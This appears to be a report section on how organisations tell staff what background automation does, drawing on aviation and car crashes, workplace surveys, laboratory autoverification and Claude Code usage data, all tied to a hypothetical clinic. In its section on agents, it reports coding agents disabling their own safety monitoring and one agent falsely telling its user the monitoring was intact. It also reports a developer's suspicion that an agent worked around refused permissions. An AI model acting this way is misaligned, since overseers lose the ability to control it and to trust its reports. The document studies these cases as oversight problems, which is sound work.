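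The FAA took this flight as evidence that an average crew with no prior awareness could work out the problem and deal with it. That inference is weak because an extra pilot spotted the answer on this flight, and an average crew does not have one. After the flight, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the cutout switches, so the next day's crew did not know the most useful thing the previous crew had learned. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before they lost control, 13 minutes after take-off.

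Indonesia's investigators thought that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for speed trim. If so, the crew would have believed roughly what Boeing had decided to tell outsiders. The mistake could also delay their response, because MCAS moves the stabilizer faster than a pilot would expect from speed trim with the flaps up. The crew also had to attend to other warnings caused by the same sensor.

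Ignorance of MCAS was only one factor in the crash. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, an article from Cranfield University, notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors. The flight might have ended differently with a properly calibrated sensor, a second sensor as a check or a fuller entry in the maintenance log. An investigation can establish that each factor was present, but not whether the crash would have happened without it.

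### Disclosure before the second crash

The months between the crashes provide a rough test of whether telling people about the automation is enough. On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin with instructions for pilots, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring crews to follow a revised procedure for unwanted stabilizer movement. Neither document mentioned MCAS. When airlines asked for more information, Boeing sent them a message on 10 November that named MCAS and explained how it worked.

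The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed four months later, after a sensor fault triggered MCAS four times during a flight of about six minutes. Airlines already had an emergency procedure and a description of MCAS by then, so disclosure in that form did not prevent a second accident. Better disclosure might still have helped, because informing an airline does not ensure that its pilots understand the system. The captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's 737 MAX simulator, so the case does not show how a crew that had practised the failure would have responded.

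Before allowing the aircraft to fly again, the FAA required changes to what pilots learn and see:

- *Manuals.* Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures. The checklist for a runaway stabilizer now covers movement that is continuous or does not suit the flight conditions, which includes the stop-and-start pattern of a faulty MCAS.
- *Training.* Pilots at US airlines must complete special training before flying the aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*, it includes simulator practice in responding to MCAS failures.
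- *Displays.* An alert now appears on every 737 MAX when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. Boeing had intended that alert to be standard, but until then it worked only on aircraft whose owners had chosen an optional gauge. If a sensor disagreement disables MCAS, a light reading "SPEED TRIM FAIL" stays on for the rest of the flight.

The new displays show disagreement and failure but not each normal activation, which the FAA saw no need to announce. This is one answer to a question Degani and Heymann left to designers, namely which events deserve a notice. The clinic could likewise leave routine filing unannounced but keep a notice on the inbox for as long as the tool is not working. The optional gauge is also a warning for buyers, because the clinic's version of the software may lack an alert that the supplier considers standard.

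Besides better-informed pilots, the FAA wanted the aircraft to remain safe after a stabilizer fault regardless of how quickly the crew carried out a procedure, so Boeing also changed the software. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and it can't move the stabilizer so far that pilots are unable to counter it with the control column. These changes arrived together with the new training and displays, so the aircraft's later record can't show how much each contributed to safety.

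The pilots had seconds to diagnose a fault while alarms sounded. Clinic staff might have hours to recall a wrong reply, or at least to phone the patient, so a good written explanation is more useful to them than it was to the pilots. But both crews knew at once that something was wrong, and the clinic may not find out for days.

### The car that did not brake

Both 737 MAX crews faced automation that acted when they had no reason to expect it. In a crash in Tempe, Arizona, the automation did not act when people might reasonably have expected it to. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo controlled by Uber's own experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over if necessary.

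The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out a sequence that lasted less than six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | What the operator was told |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman, then repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict her path | Nothing |
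| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and started a one-second delay before any braking | Nothing |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay and began to slow the car gently | An alert sounded |

Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, leaving any further action to the operator. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off whenever Uber's system was driving.

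Someone who knew the Volvo came with emergency braking could easily have assumed that it still worked. Staff at the clinic could make a similar mistake if installing the message tool switched off an older inbox rule that marked any message containing "chest pain" as urgent. They would remember the old rule and keep relying on it. A description of a new tool therefore needs to list the safeguards the tool turns off as well as what it does.

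It is less certain that a mistaken belief of this kind caused the crash. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the driving system's display. After studying video from inside the car, the board concluded that she had been looking at her phone. It gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The "opposite error" is plain in the car's design, but it is only a guess about her thinking, because the video can't show what she expected the car to do.

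The operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, well short of the half-hour vigilance limit that Bainbridge cited. One distracted operator can't disprove that limit, but the case suggests that an organisation should not treat half an hour as safe, particularly when the person has a phone within reach.

Telling the operator about the delay might have made her more watchful, but better detection would have left her less to do. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the board its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made this estimate itself, knowing exactly which situation the software had to handle.

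### Invisible automation

In 2022 Carl Macrae, who studies risk at Nottingham University Business School, published a re-analysis of the Tempe crash based on 48 public reports by government bodies, companies and journalists. He sorted the sources of risk into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with what people know) and cultural. One of the organisational risks was "invisible automation", a name for automation whose activity people cannot follow. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024), a later study based on interviews about AI in healthcare, defines it as weaknesses or gaps in the processes that keep people aware of a highly automated system's status, activities and decisions, give them insight into these, and alert them when necessary.

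The Tempe car fits this definition well. Its system tracked the woman for more than five seconds and detected an emergency, but did not alert the operator until a fifth of a second before impact. The MAX fits too, although its crews could feel the effects of MCAS even though they could not identify the cause.

Macrae classed invisible automation as an organisational risk and put technical features that hide or disguise a hazard in a separate category, "hazard masking". Suppose the clinic's tool records every message it files, but nobody has the job of reading the log. The automation is still invisible in Macrae's sense because the clinic has no process for getting that information to anyone. Buying a product with a better log would not help. The clinic would have to give someone the job of reading it and the time to do so.

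The 48 reports are all about one crash. They describe it in detail, and readers can use some accounts to correct others, but they are not 48 separate examples of invisible automation. Invisible automation is best treated as a well-described pattern to look for elsewhere.

### Instructions that agents took as permission

Boeing could have described MCAS fully, because its engineers had specified what it would do. An AI agent is harder to describe in advance, because it works out many of its own steps from its instructions. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which agents doing routine coding work took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely told its user that it had left the monitoring in place, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

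Staff had given the agents ordinary coding tasks, but the agents interpreted the instructions as covering much more. This can happen even when everyone has read an accurate description of the tool. For example, a practice manager going on leave might tell an agent to stop sending her notifications, meaning only the daily summary. The agent might also turn off the warning that replies are going out without approval, and she would not know it had done so.

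The false denial is a further problem because the obvious way to check what the tool has done is to ask it. The clinic would need a record that the tool can't alter, and it would be safer still if the tool had no access to the settings for its own warnings.

OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Its account covers two incidents that the company found and chose to publish. Nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many similar tasks its agents completed without touching the monitoring and how many cases went unnoticed.

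## Interviews and surveys: what staff say they know about the automation around them

Interviews and surveys cover the ordinary working days that accident reports leave out. They are the most direct way to find out what people believe about a tool and what they would like to know about it. They are much weaker evidence about the tool itself, or about how carefully people check it. For example, a nurse can sincerely but mistakenly report reading every draft before approving it.

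Staff also cannot describe a tool they have never noticed. If a researcher asked the clinic's staff whether software handles any of their messages without human involvement, the receptionist who joined last month would sincerely say no. The researcher could not distinguish that answer from the same answer given at a clinic that has no such tool.

### Guessing whether the workplace has AI

Gallup, the US polling company, used to ask employees whether their organisation had implemented AI without offering "don't know" as an answer. In May 2025, 44% said yes and 56% said no. Gallup concluded that the format encouraged guessing and added a "don't know" option. According to the human resources news site HR Grapevine (2025), 40% then said no and 23% said they did not know, which leaves about 37% for yes.

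The old and new figures are not directly comparable, and some employers will have adopted AI in the months between. But the share answering "no" fell by 16 points, while the share answering "yes" fell by only about 7. Many of the people who had been answering "no" probably did not know whether their employer had adopted AI.

Staff furthest from the decision were the least likely to know whether their organisation had implemented AI. Among those who managed no one, 26% did not know, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. In the second quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 47% of US employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41% a quarter earlier, while the share who were unsure stayed at one in five. The question covers every kind of AI at work, including chatbots that people open themselves, so it gives no separate figure for background tools. Staff are unlikely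 to know more about tools that never appear on a screen.

A "don't know" option also helps only if people agree on what counts as AI. An older Australian study, the Human Technology Institute's *Invisible Bystanders* (2024), suggests they don't. Researchers interviewed 12 stakeholders, including union representatives, and then ran online groups with 82 nurses, retail workers and federal public servants. For about two weeks, the workers kept a journal of any AI or automation they met on each shift. Nurses listed ultrasound machines and swipe cards, public servants listed Excel, and retail workers listed barcode scanners. After seeing a broader definition with examples, the workers noticed more and more AI in their daily routines. Their early answers had depended on their idea of AI as much as on what their employers had installed.

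The same workers said they heard about new systems through orders or rumours, and many did not know whom to ask about them. Training was mostly online video, which one public servant described clicking through until it was done. It focused on how to use a system and did not explain how the system works.

That omission matters more for a tool that nobody opens. A course on using the clinic's message tool would teach staff to approve a draft, but might never mention the 120 messages a day that the tool files. The Australian fieldwork ended in April 2024 and much of it concerned rostering software, self-checkouts and patient monitors, so it is best read as a record of that period. The institute also has its own position, which is that workers should have a larger say in how employers introduce AI.

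### When staff find out by accident

The best-known figure on whether staff mind hidden AI tools, rather than whether they know about them, comes from Workday, which sells software for managing staff and AI agents. Its *AI Agents Are Here—But Don't Call Them Boss* (2025) reported that only 24% of employees were comfortable with AI agents "operating in the background without human knowledge", compared with 75% who were comfortable working alongside an agent and 30% with having one as a manager.

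The announcement calls the respondents employees and workers, but the survey covered 2,950 full-time decision-makers and people who lead software implementation, who are more likely to choose a background tool than to discover one. An agent that works "without human knowledge" is presumably one that nobody knows about, so the survey can't show how the clinic's receptionist would feel about a tool that the practice manager knows about. People Managing People's *Do Your Employees Know They're Working Alongside AI Agents?*, an article on a human resources trade site, repeats the figure as the share comfortable with agents working without *their* knowledge. It adds that three out of four workers are "drawing a clear line", though some of those three may have had no strong feelings.

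The article's own interviews are more informative. Mike Rolfe, a vice president at the construction-scheduling company Outbuild, described an agent that watched customer accounts, booked calls on behalf of account staff and drafted reports without anyone triggering it. Leaders knew about the agent, but the wider team did not, partly because everyone inside the company called it an "automation". One team member found out during a call, when a customer mentioned a meeting that the employee had never arranged. It took weeks to repair trust within the team.

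Outbuild now requires that when an AI system does something another person will see, the person whose name is on it must know beforehand. The team also replaced the word "automation" with plain descriptions, such as saying that the system will book meetings and notify customers under the employee's name. This is one executive's recollection of one incident, but it shows how a manager can believe that everyone has heard about a tool when they have heard only a general term for it. At the clinic, the replies that go out when there are more than 100 unread messages presumably carry somebody's name too.

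Staff who are told that a tool exists may still have no way to oversee it. Steven Betito of the hosting company Elestio told the same site that his firm introduced each agent to the team as an AI with a documented role, but that for the first few months nobody had decided who should review unclear cases. When staff emailed an agent an ambiguous request, the agent interpreted it as best it could, and the result sometimes went live with no clear human reviewer. The company now requires a named approver for any action above a set threshold.

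### Using a device and supervising a system

Macrae's interviews about AI in English healthcare provide early evidence of what that kind of oversight requires. He interviewed 35 people, five of them twice, between August 2019 and August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Seventeen worked for regulators or national standards bodies, and seven for technology companies. Only six were clinicians and three were healthcare managers. Most interviewees were thinking of software that reads medical images.

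Macrae took the term "invisible automation" from his study of the Tempe crash and sorted the interview transcripts using that study's categories. The term's presence in the results is therefore weak evidence that the problem is common. But he dropped one of the original categories because nothing in the interviews supported it, so the interviews did affect which categories he kept.

Participants expected professionals and AI to work side by side, and said this required a system to show "its current state and current reasoning". Macrae calls the remedy visible automation. However, a system can explain its reasoning without showing its current state. The clinic's tool might explain every message it filed on Monday very well and still leave the manager unaware that it had stopped on Tuesday.

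One participant distinguished "how to use a device versus how to supervise a system". The nurse who reads and approves a draft is using the tool, and she can judge each result as she sees it. Supervising the tool includes the messages that never reach her. Somebody has to know what a normal day's filing looks like, check a sample, and notice when the pattern changes. Participants thought supervisors would need training as fundamental as learning to read an X-ray, and the power to override the system. One clinician's rule of thumb was to keep auditing 10% of images, which for the clinic's 120 filed messages would be 12 a day.

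The closest parallel in these interviews to the clinic's unread filing was "hard" triage of X-rays, in which software removes apparently normal films from the radiologist's list, so no clinician ever looks at them. A healthcare manager feared that nobody would care about a case once a system had labelled it normal, and that the patient might come back six months later with something that had been obvious all along.

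Participants also disagreed about whether anyone would supervise the AI. One technology developer thought the risks were minimal because nobody would deploy AI without supervision. Clinicians replied, in effect, that some departments had established ways of catching errors and others did not. A supplier and a clinic with these different views could sign a contract, each relying on the other's checks.

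### Wanting to know, and wanting to go home

In a more recent study, *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 about agentic AI. These systems plan and carry out several steps of work themselves.

A physician imagined such a system organising the entire workflow "behind the scenes". One nurse would gladly have let it coordinate next steps but still wanted to know "what it has done and where things have been changed", especially when a change affected a patient. Another wanted to check what the system had entered in the records. Both were asking for a history of changes. Others asked for reasons as well, and one nurse also wanted to know what she could do if she disagreed.

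Participants in both professions had a practical motive, since they expected to remain responsible for whatever the system did. One nurse pointed out that a patient harmed by the AI's mistake will come to the staff about it.

But the same interviews also give a reason not to tell everyone everything. Another nurse said that you are never "done" when a system keeps running in the background, because you keep wondering what it is doing and whether you need to step in. Mache and colleagues use the term "second-order workload" for the work of monitoring, checking and correcting automated work. A notice for each of the clinic's 120 filed messages would meet the first nurse's request but give the second more to think about in the evening.

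The clinic could help both by giving staff a list of the tool's changes at the start of each shift and naming one person to watch the tool until the next. Everyone else would then know they didn't have to watch it that evening. Communicating the level of automation usually means telling people what they must check, but it can also include telling them when they no longer need to check.

Most of these accounts describe systems the participants had never worked with. Before each interview, the researchers also read out a description of agentic AI as able to start and coordinate actions, which may have prompted some of the worries about control. The study is therefore a good guide to the questions staff will ask before a tool arrives, but they may have different questions after using it for a year.

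### Confident users who doubt the agent's account

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software developers between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 about AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Developers start these agents themselves, so the agents are not strictly background tools, but once started they can work at length and launch other agents. Developers are also about as well equipped as any workforce to understand such software.

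Of the 115 survey respondents, 84 (73.0%) said they fully understood how agents behaved, 28 (24.3%) said they partly did, and one reported no understanding. Yet 72 (62.6%) doubted that agents were taking the actions they reported, so at least 41 respondents had these doubts despite saying they fully understood how agents behaved.

The two answers can be consistent. One respondent reported understanding the technical setup but still sometimes doubting whether agents did what they claimed. A nurse could know exactly what the clinic's tool is allowed to do and still distrust its report that it had sent nothing that morning. The interviews also suggest that participants' "understanding" was fairly limited. They felt sure about output they could inspect, but much less sure how an agent decided what to do, when it would ask permission or where their data went. One participant reported understanding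 only "observable things", and a background tool offers very few of those.

Almost half the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, compared with about a quarter of those surveyed. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly. One possible reason for the gap is that interviewees were asked to explain themselves, while survey respondents only ticked a box. The researchers also note that people tend to overestimate their understanding of a subject, and nobody tested the 84 people who claimed to understand fully.

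A short test would reveal more than asking staff to rate their own understanding. The clinic's nurses might all say they fully understand the tool and still not know what happens to a new draft when 101 messages are unread.

In two of the interviews, developers described losing track of what an agent was doing. One said it was impossible to see what sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent starts, were doing or what instructions they were following. The other was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer concluded that it had found a way around the refusals.

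Salerno and colleagues are more cautious about that episode. An agent that is refused an action may look for another way to finish the task, and that way may be within its permissions. The developer could not tell. An agent that doesn't ask for permission could be respecting the limits or evading them, which was also the difficulty with Norman's silent captain. A display of the current mode, with a list of refused actions and what the agent did instead, would have helped.

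The researchers also recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A nurse at the clinic who rejects a draft may dislike the wording, or she may think software shouldn't write to this patient at all. A single "Reject" button records both objections the same way, so the tool may produce a politer draft even when she objects to software writing to the patient.

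In other interviews too, agents were permitted to do more than people intended. A developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others as well. Its action rights allowed these changes, but the developer had not expected them.

Self-reports are particularly doubtful when people describe their own diligence. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions on permissions, 70.1% said they paid close attention to them, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, so at least 24 people said the first but not the second. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since usage data from one of these products show that people approve nearly every request. Salerno and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which programmers reviewed differently from how they had said they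 would.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) is an interview study of developers. As Salerno and colleagues summarise it, developers oversee agents in four ways: they set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs, or review the results afterwards. Joint planning and live watching are hardly practical for clinic staff when a tool acts on incoming messages 200 times a day. Staff have to rely on the limits and the review, so they need to know exactly what the limits are and where to find the record of the tool's actions.

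Many developers wanted such a record, and 57.9% asked for audit logs or other lasting information. But 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, so developers who ask for a log may not always read it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make the important actions easier to find, which is different from showing more information.

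### People who chose not to look

Most of the people in these studies wanted to see more of what the software did, but Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, found some who preferred to see less. They interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, chatbots with a lasting memory and a personal relationship with the user. Nine described the companion as a romantic partner. Many of these companions resemble background tools in that they wake on a timer, act while the user is away, and may send unrequested messages.

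One participant went to a lot of trouble to connect an email tool that let her companion write to pen pals by itself, partly so she would not have to see the letters. Another rarely interfered with what her companion wrote in its diary. Both had the technical knowledge to set up the systems themselves, but they saw privacy as part of treating the companion as a partner. The second woman intervened, however, when her companion disclosed her occupation in a forum post, and she had it delete and revise the text.

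From cases like these, Feng, Xiao and Shen argue for "protective visibility". Users need not review what a companion writes about itself. However close the relationship, though, they should always be able to inspect and correct any record about them, including the system's guesses and what a request to forget something really removes. The same applies to any action with consequences beyond the relationship, such as a purchase, a public post or a message to someone else. This includes the letters to pen pals, because real people received them.

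The researchers also read the code and instructions of 12 open-source companions and office-style assistants. They did not run the software, so their findings concern its design. In one companion, whatever the AI model writes after a silence goes straight to the user's phone unless the model produces a specific marker for taking no action. One assistant's instructions direct the model to end a mistaken background run without notifying anyone, but no code enforces this. Users can't tell from the outside whether the program enforces a limit or the model has only been instructed to follow it. The clinic should state in its description of the tool which limits the program enforces, and especially whether it enforces the rule that drafts wait for approval.

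The participants were ten women from one social media platform, nearly all in romantic relationships with their software, and they differ greatly from a clinic's staff. A nurse has no reason to respect the privacy of a message sorter, and patients have not agreed that nobody should look at what it does. The case for choosing what to show applies better to a clinic than the participants' reasons for not looking. Even so, the clinic could hide little on this principle, since nearly everything its tool does concerns a patient or reaches one. It might leave out how the tool indexes its files or retries a failed connection.

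Following the principle would also show staff information that an ordinary activity log may omit. Suppose the tool has stored a note that a patient often writes about minor complaints, and uses it to select which messages to file unread. The log would show each filing but perhaps not the note behind it. Staff ought to be able to find and correct that note before the patient writes about something serious.

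Protective visibility is incomplete as a rule for the clinic, though, because it covers what a system records and what it does to others, but not whether the system is running or which mode it is in. Someone who talks to a companion every day will soon notice if it goes quiet. But a message tool that stopped at seven in the morning would create no new records about patients and send nothing to anyone, so a display that followed the principle strictly would not show that the tool had stopped.

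## Records from deployed tools: laboratory results, scan triage and AI agents

Software usually records what it did and which buttons people pressed, so the evidence doesn't depend on people's memory or their own view of how careful they are. Hospital laboratories are a good place to start because many have, for years, let software release test results without anyone reading them first, and have had to document how they do it.

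### Test results that go out unread

Laboratories call this autoverification. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes a laboratory that has used such a system since 2012. It defines autoverification as a computer system automatically releasing results to patients' records under rules that the laboratory's medical staff have set, documented and tested. Most of these systems are therefore not AI, but they still work as background automation because a finished measurement triggers them and nobody sees most of their decisions.

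Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, set out the standard rules for laboratories in Croatia. The software releases a result only if it passes all of them:

- the record includes the patient's age and sex;
- the analyser reported no error that could affect the result;
- the sample is free of interference, for example from burst red blood cells;
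- the result is within a range the laboratory has chosen for that test;
- the result is not so extreme that a clinician needs to hear about it urgently;
- the result has not changed too much since the patient's last test.

Anything that fails a rule waits for a person.

The last rule requires a limit for "too much". *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Beijing hospital set one by combining the analyser's own variation with the normal variation within a person. For TSH, the hormone that drives the thyroid, these are 7.1% and 21.2%, so the limit is √2 × 1.96 × √(7.1² + 21.2²), or about 62%. A patient's TSH could rise by half within two months and the result would still be released without anyone reading it, if it met the other rules. A doctor would therefore be mistaken to read "autoverified"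 as "normal", because it means only that the result is plausible.

### What laboratories write down

ISO 15189 (ISO, 2022), the international standard for medical laboratories, sets four conditions for releasing results automatically. The laboratory must specify and approve the criteria, keep them readily available, and ensure that the people who authorise results understand them. It must validate the criteria before use, review them regularly and recheck them after relevant changes to the reporting system. Staff must be able to identify results the software has held for manual review and, where appropriate, look up who reviewed them and when. The laboratory must also be able to suspend the automation quickly. A separate clause requires a plan for continuing work when automated selection and reporting fails.

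The condition about held results would help the clinic most. A label such as "left for staff by the message tool" on the 30 untouched messages would show the new receptionist that the tool exists and has already sorted the day's messages.

Requiring people to understand the criteria also goes further than requiring a manual, but ISO requires this only of the people who authorise results. Rimac and colleagues, by contrast, want the laboratory to train its staff on the rules before the system goes live, and they ask the head of the team that runs it to keep all employees informed about its status and any improvements. They also recommend that the laboratory manager sign off the test report and that the team check the system at least once a year.

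Testing has two phases. In the first, the team enters invented cases, including absurd ones, with values just below, exactly at and just above every limit. In the second, the team compares the software's decisions with a person's on the same results and closely examines any result the software would release but the person would not. The software may not release any real result automatically during either phase.

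The clinic could copy both phases. The first suits fixed rules. The clinic would test the tool with 99, 100 and 101 unread messages, but someone would have to know about the 100-message rule to think of this test. The second suits the AI that sorts the messages, because nobody can list its limits in advance. A nurse would sort a few hundred messages without seeing the tool's choices, and the team would then examine every message that the tool would have filed but the nurse would have read.

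*Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes a system with 25,487 rules that evaluates results 1.1 million times a day and produces about 80,000 reports automatically. Although the rules are fixed, the paper describes the workload of validating such a system by hand as massive.

The doctor who ordered a test may not be told that the result was released automatically. Rimac and colleagues say that the laboratory's computer system must record which results it released automatically, but that the report need not mention it. ISO asks for the report, or a readily available record, to identify whoever reviewed the results and authorised their release. This is awkward when a rule released the result. If the laboratory names the specialist who approved the rules, a reader could easily assume that this specialist had looked at the result.

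A laboratory can justify not telling the doctor about the automation, because the doctor will read the result anyway and can question it if it doesn't fit the patient. This would be much harder to justify at the clinic, because no one further along reads a message that the tool has filed, and the only person who could object is a patient who doesn't know it was filed.

### How much goes out, and how much of it is wrong

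Published release rates depend heavily on what a laboratory counts. In *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results*, Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić counted single results across 167 tests. Gao and colleagues counted thyroid specimens, and *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* counted both single tests and whole tubes of blood.

| Source | Unit | Share that met the rules for automatic release |
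|---|---|---|
| Miler and colleagues | Single result | 80.7% |
| Gao and colleagues | Thyroid specimen | 75.2%, then 77.8% after adjusting the rules |
| *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* | Single test | 71.1% |
| *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* | Whole tube | 21% |

The last two rows describe the same laboratory, where a manager could truthfully tell staff either that software releases most results or that a person is involved with most tubes. Many patients will have both results that a person checked and results that nobody checked.

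Miler and colleagues also compared the rules with the opinions of laboratory specialists. The specialists objected to 45 of the 198,879 results that met the rules for release, or about one in 4,400. They also thought that 2,057 of the 47,700 held results could have been released. The data were retrospective, so the comparison measures agreement between the rules and the specialists, not harm to patients.

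During a trial run in Beijing, the system passed 4,540 specimens, and senior technologists rechecked 151 of them and found no mistakes. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%, or some 90 of the specimens passed in the trial. A sample that small could not have detected an error rate like Miler and colleagues', which is about a hundred times lower than 2%. For the three months of routine use that followed, Gao and colleagues report a manual check of specimens the system had *held*. That is the right way to find rules that are too strict, and it led them to relax some, but it can't find specimens that were wrongly released.

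The two studies use "false positive" in opposite senses. Miler and colleagues mean a wrongly released result, while Gao and colleagues mean a result that the system held unnecessarily. A clinic reporting its tool's mistakes to staff would do better with a plain description such as "filed but should have been read".

These rates come from fixed rules applied to numbers from regularly checked instruments, so they give little evidence of how often an AI model will misjudge a paragraph from a worried patient. The clinic can use the same method, and it should draw its sample from the filed messages.

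### Scans that move up the list

Radiology triage software examines a scan soon after the scanner produces it. If the software finds signs of an urgent condition, such as bleeding in the brain, it alerts a clinician or moves the scan up the reading list. The radiologist still reads every scan.

US device rules include that last point in the definition of triage software. Section 892.2080 of the federal medical device regulations describes the software as working in parallel with normal care, without removing cases from the reading queue or directing the reader to a particular place on the image. This differs from the "hard" triage of X-rays that Macrae's interviewees described.

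The same section requires the manufacturer's labelling to state which patients the software is for, who should use it and with what training, when it may fail or perform worse than expected, and which scanners and image settings it works with. The labelling must also include operating instructions and a detailed summary of performance tests, covering accuracy and the effect on waiting times.

That is a fairly full account of the product, but it can't cover the state of one hospital's installation on a particular night. When a scan has no flag, the software may have examined it and found nothing to flag, or it may never have examined it because the image settings were wrong or the connection had failed. The two cases look the same on a plain reading list. Separate marks for "checked, nothing flagged" and "not checked" would let the radiologist tell them apart.

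Reordering scans delays some of them even when the software is working. Suppose ten scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. Moving the eighth to the front brings it forward by 42 minutes and delays each of the seven scans it overtakes by six. If one of those seven shows a bleed that the software missed, six minutes may not matter much, but the delay could be far longer if the radiologist is reassured by the missing flag and takes a break. The hospital's records would show when someone opened each scan, but not whether the radiologist relied on the flag, followed a department rule or took the next scan on the list.

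### People approve nearly everything

AI agents leave much more detailed records of what their users do. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was set to ask permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, the figure that Salerno and colleagues cite. Anthropic describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

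Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. The two numbers may cover different users and periods, so they don't establish that people have become less careful.

A high approval rate does not establish carelessness either. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97. Anthropic's comparison of prompts with plans is better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are evidently willing to refuse. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and someone may reject a safe one because they would rather do the job differently. Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, would show whether people read the prompts.

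Settings files are more revealing because they show what people do to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything on the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed. Some of these users knew exactly what they were allowing and others may have thought they were approving one familiar program, but the rule in the file is the same either way.

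### When software does the approving

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of the company's plans since 14 August 2026. Users who had not chosen a setting received a notice in the product, and those who had might be asked once whether to switch.

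Auto mode also changes how existing settings work. While it is on, the software ignores the broadest allow-rules, such as the one for Python, but leaves the settings file unchanged. The rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. An IT manager therefore needs to know the mode, as well as the file's contents, to tell what the agent may do.

The level of automation can also drop during a session. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to prompting a person for approval. If it is running without a screen, nobody can respond to the prompt, so the software ends the process. Stopping is a sensible precaution, but staff at a clinic using a tool built this way might find out only by noticing unusually little activity.

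Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. This fits the idea that a person clicking "approve" is a weak safeguard. The comparison is limited because the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, an AI model graded the harm, and users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. Anthropic was also arguing for its own new default.

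### Experienced users let go and step in

An earlier analysis, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that more experienced users of Claude Code were more likely to let it run with full automatic approval, but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages), and experienced users did so in about 9%.

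Anthropic attributes this to users changing how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

The figures are compatible with that, but Anthropic itself offers other explanations. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may be people adjusting the product to their preferences. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The analysis covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from the rest from the start.

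Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical information or a correction, 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% as cases where the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic had Claude infer these reasons from session records rather than asking the users.

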